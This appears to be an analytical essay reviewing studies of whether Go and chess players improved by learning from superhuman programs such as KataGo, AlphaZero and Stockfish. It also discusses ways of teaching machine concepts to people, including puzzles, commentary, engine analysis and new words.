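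Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, looked for such an effect across the whole profession. They took more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, judged each of them. The score for a move is

DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's choice − win rate after the human's move)

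where DQI stands for Decision Quality Index and the win rates are percentages. If KataGo's own choice would give a 54% chance of winning and the human's move gives 51%, the move scores 97.

The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the data had played before. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game with its first new sequence at move 10 scores 50. This index also jumped after 2016, even though new sequences should come later as the record of past games grows.

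They then combined the two measures in a regression that allowed for differences between players and between stages of the game. In the table, zero is the quality of ordinary moves played before superhuman programs appeared.

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move that makes a game new | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to roughly 18 points over the opening. This is the increase in KataGo's estimate of a player's winning chances if the opponent has not improved.

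The table gives weaker support to the claim in the study's title that novelty raised the quality of moves. Before 2016, new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on average. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09, but new moves were still no better than the others. New moves are also too rare to explain much of the average improvement of about 0.6 points. If every game contributes 60 moves and one of them counts as new, the extra gain on new moves accounts for 0.51/60, or less than 0.01 points, of that improvement.

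Novelty could still matter more than this arithmetic implies, because every move after the new one is also played from an unfamiliar position, and the regression counts those moves as ordinary. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs increased novelty, which then improved play. Players could equally have improved for some other reason and abandoned established sequences of moves because they now knew which ones were poor.

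A comparison over time has no control group, but Bilalić and colleagues describe two other Go studies that help address this. In one, Choi and colleagues found that move quality stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. Move quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with young players gaining most. The timing suggests that having a program to consult improved play more than seeing AlphaGo win did.

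The other study compared players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, with players who had access. Only those with access improved significantly. Military service presumably also leaves less time for Go, so it would help to know whether soldiers also fell behind before the new programs were available. Still, this is the closest thing to an experiment on the question, and its result agrees with the evidence from the dates.

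### Memorised moves or better judgement

A professional could improve in these statistics by memorising a program's moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

About 40% of all human moves matched KataGo's choice. The researchers removed these and found a similar rise in quality among the remaining 60%. This is good evidence against the simplest form of memorisation, in which players reproduce the best move and otherwise play as before. The evidence is weaker if players had memorised moves from other programs, because the analysis would count those moves as the players' own whenever they differed from KataGo's.

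They also found that quality rose for moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had become new, so a player could not have memorised the whole board. But Go players also memorise sequences for a single corner, and two games can differ in one corner while following the same learned pattern in another. A player could therefore use a memorised sequence at move 30 in a game that counts as new from move 9.

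In another test, the researchers examined the reply a player made just after the opponent first departed from KataGo's choices. These replies also improved. Some may have been prepared in advance, since players study common mistakes, but no one can prepare for every departure.

Finally, they added 600,000 moves from games the program played against itself and dated them just before the change, so that a human who copied one of these sequences would no longer count as original. The rise in novelty hardly changed. But at 60 moves a game, 600,000 moves is only about 10,000 games, far fewer than professionals could have explored between them with their own programs.

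Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't be the only explanation. That seems right, since the tests have different weaknesses and their results agree. But players who do more than memorise whole games don't necessarily understand the program's reasons. A professional who has learned a hundred corner patterns from a program and has a good sense of when each one fits would pass all these tests.

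Anicker studied 271 hours of commentary on world championship chess matches and the tournaments that decide the challenger. The commentators describe a drawback of learning from engines, which is that players memorise long opening lines and often make mistakes soon after the opponent leaves them. One commentator at the 2024 championship called the gap between a player's preparation and understanding "terrible", and blamed it on an assistant that is "far, far too strong for you".

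This doesn't contradict the Go result. A player's first unprepared move may be better than it would have been ten years earlier and still be much worse than the memorised moves before it. Schut and colleagues say that people can't acquire a machine's computing power but can learn ideas it found by using that power. Memorising a line also gives players the result of a calculation that no person could have done, but it stops helping once the opponent plays a different move.

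### No similar jump in chess

Bilalić and colleagues looked for a comparable change among the best chess players. For each year from 1985 to 2021, they took the top 20 players, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65. They compared 11.6 million moves by these players and their opponents with the choices of Stockfish 16, using a statistical method that searches for dates when a trend suddenly shifts.

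The under-20s improved abruptly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet spread. The top 20 improved gradually from the mid-1990s, levelled off in the early 2010s and got slightly worse at the end of the decade. Their results show no distinct change when AlphaZero and Leela arrived.

The most likely reason is that chess players already had superhuman engines to learn from. By 2006 the best engine on sale had reached the rating of the strongest human players, so the neural programs were an improvement on something already excellent. Go professionals had nothing comparable until they gained access to such a program within about a year. Bilalić and colleagues cite earlier evidence that access made a difference in chess too. In the 1980s, West German players, who could get chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who mostly could not.

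The measure may also miss what players took from AlphaZero. It scores only how good a move is, so it can't detect a change in preference between two equally good moves. It also leaves out the first ten moves of each game, whereas the Go study covers only the early part of the game. Players sometimes avoid the engine's first choice on purpose. Anicker suggests that this explains the decline at the end of the 2010s, as players steered games into positions their opponents had not studied. According to TechSpot, the journalist Peter Doggers has similarly observed that top players have given up on gaining a clear advantage from the opening and look for surprising moves that the computer rates as equal.

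Newer evidence suggests that chess players in general have improved since. Elo ratings measure players only against one another, so they don't change if everyone improves by the same amount. The pattern of results can still change, because stronger players draw more often. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) found that players after the Covid pandemic got the results that higher-rated players used to get. Treating the later ratings as if they were higher accounts for more than 90% of the shift in wins and draws.

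The adjustment is larger for lower-rated players. Ben-Moshe and Genesove interpret this as a sign that players at all levels adopted new technology and that weaker players gained more from it. This would fit the lack of a jump among the top 20, who had the least left to gain. But online play and lessons could have had the same effect as better engines, so the pattern doesn't show which technology was responsible.

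### New words, commentary and questions

Chess engines output moves and numbers, and the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study were also given no explanation in words. Been Kim, one of the researchers on that study, and two colleagues have since argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) that people will need new words to understand AI. They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and treat understanding AI as a communication problem. They propose neologisms, new words for human concepts that people want to teach machines or for machine concepts that people want to learn.

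In their view, a useful new word is general enough to apply more than once and specific enough to be informative. A good example from chess is *zugzwang*, a position in which every legal move makes things worse for a player who would be fine if allowed to pass. The term applies to thousands of positions but excludes most. By that standard, the descriptions that Schut and colleagues gave their concepts are too general.

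One clear weakness of the grandmaster study was that nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together. Giving each group an invented name would address this. A player could then compare positions within a group, and two players could discuss whether a name fit a new position. They would still need examples to learn what each name meant.

So far, the demonstrations have involved machines learning human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues made one new word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these words show that a machine can learn what people mean by a term. They did not test whether people can learn a machine's concept by being given a word for it. One test in chess would be to teach a word to several players separately and check whether they apply it to the same new positions.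 If they didn't, the word would have no shared meaning, even if each player thought they understood it.

Chess broadcasts show that existing words can also explain much of what an engine finds. Anicker writes that commentators at the 2013 world championship worked without an engine, so viewers with one at home often knew more than the experts. Since 2014, broadcasts have usually shown a bar that indicates which side is better according to the engine, but not the engine's top move. When the bar swings, the commentators look for the reason and put it into words. Sadler does the same for AlphaZero's games, but has more time.

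Commentary helps with another weakness of teaching by examples alone, that the learner never hears why a move is good. But the engine's output shows only which moves are good, and a commentator who knows that a move is good can usually find some reason for it, which may not be why the engine chose it. The same can happen with language models that write commentary, such as the Queen system. Knowing which concepts are active in the engine's network could narrow the choice of reasons, but it would not settle which one is right, because a concept that a probe can detect may have had no effect on the move.

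The grandmasters also couldn't ask what was wrong with their own moves. Professionals using an engine at home can find out in seconds by entering a move and looking at the reply. But they have to know which move to try, because the engine doesn't identify what they have misunderstood. A human coach who keeps track of a player's mistakes can choose the next position to expose them. A program that did the same could also draw on an engine's playing strength.

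### What each route asks of the learner

| Route | What the learner has to do | How researchers judge success |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles from concept vectors | Work out an unnamed idea from a few solved positions | The player finds AlphaZero's move in new puzzles and gives a correct reason |
| Annotated games | Follow an expert's explanation and recognise where it applies | The idea appears in later human games |
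| Analysis with an engine | Ask about the right moves and find the reasons | A strong program rates the player's moves in real games more highly |
| New words | Use the word as others do | So far, a language model responds to the word as intended |

The puzzles demand the most skill. Annotated games are the easiest to learn from because someone has already interpreted the moves, but the reader gets only the ideas the annotator noticed. An engine can help players at any level if they do more than copy its moves.

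The studies differ just as much in how they measure learning. The Go study uses millions of moves from real games, which show whether people play better when the result matters. But a rise in average move quality can't show which idea a player learned, or whether they learned a particular idea at all. The grandmaster study uses puzzles, which can test a particular idea, but it has only 103 answers and the setting is artificial.

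A direct comparison of teaching methods would be fairly easy to run with ordinary grandmasters. Three groups could spend an hour on the same puzzles from a concept vector, one with the puzzles alone, one with a strong player's comments, and one with an engine they could question. All three would then try the same new positions. If the second or third group did better, examples alone would be a poor way to teach what the extraction method finds, even if the concepts were sound.
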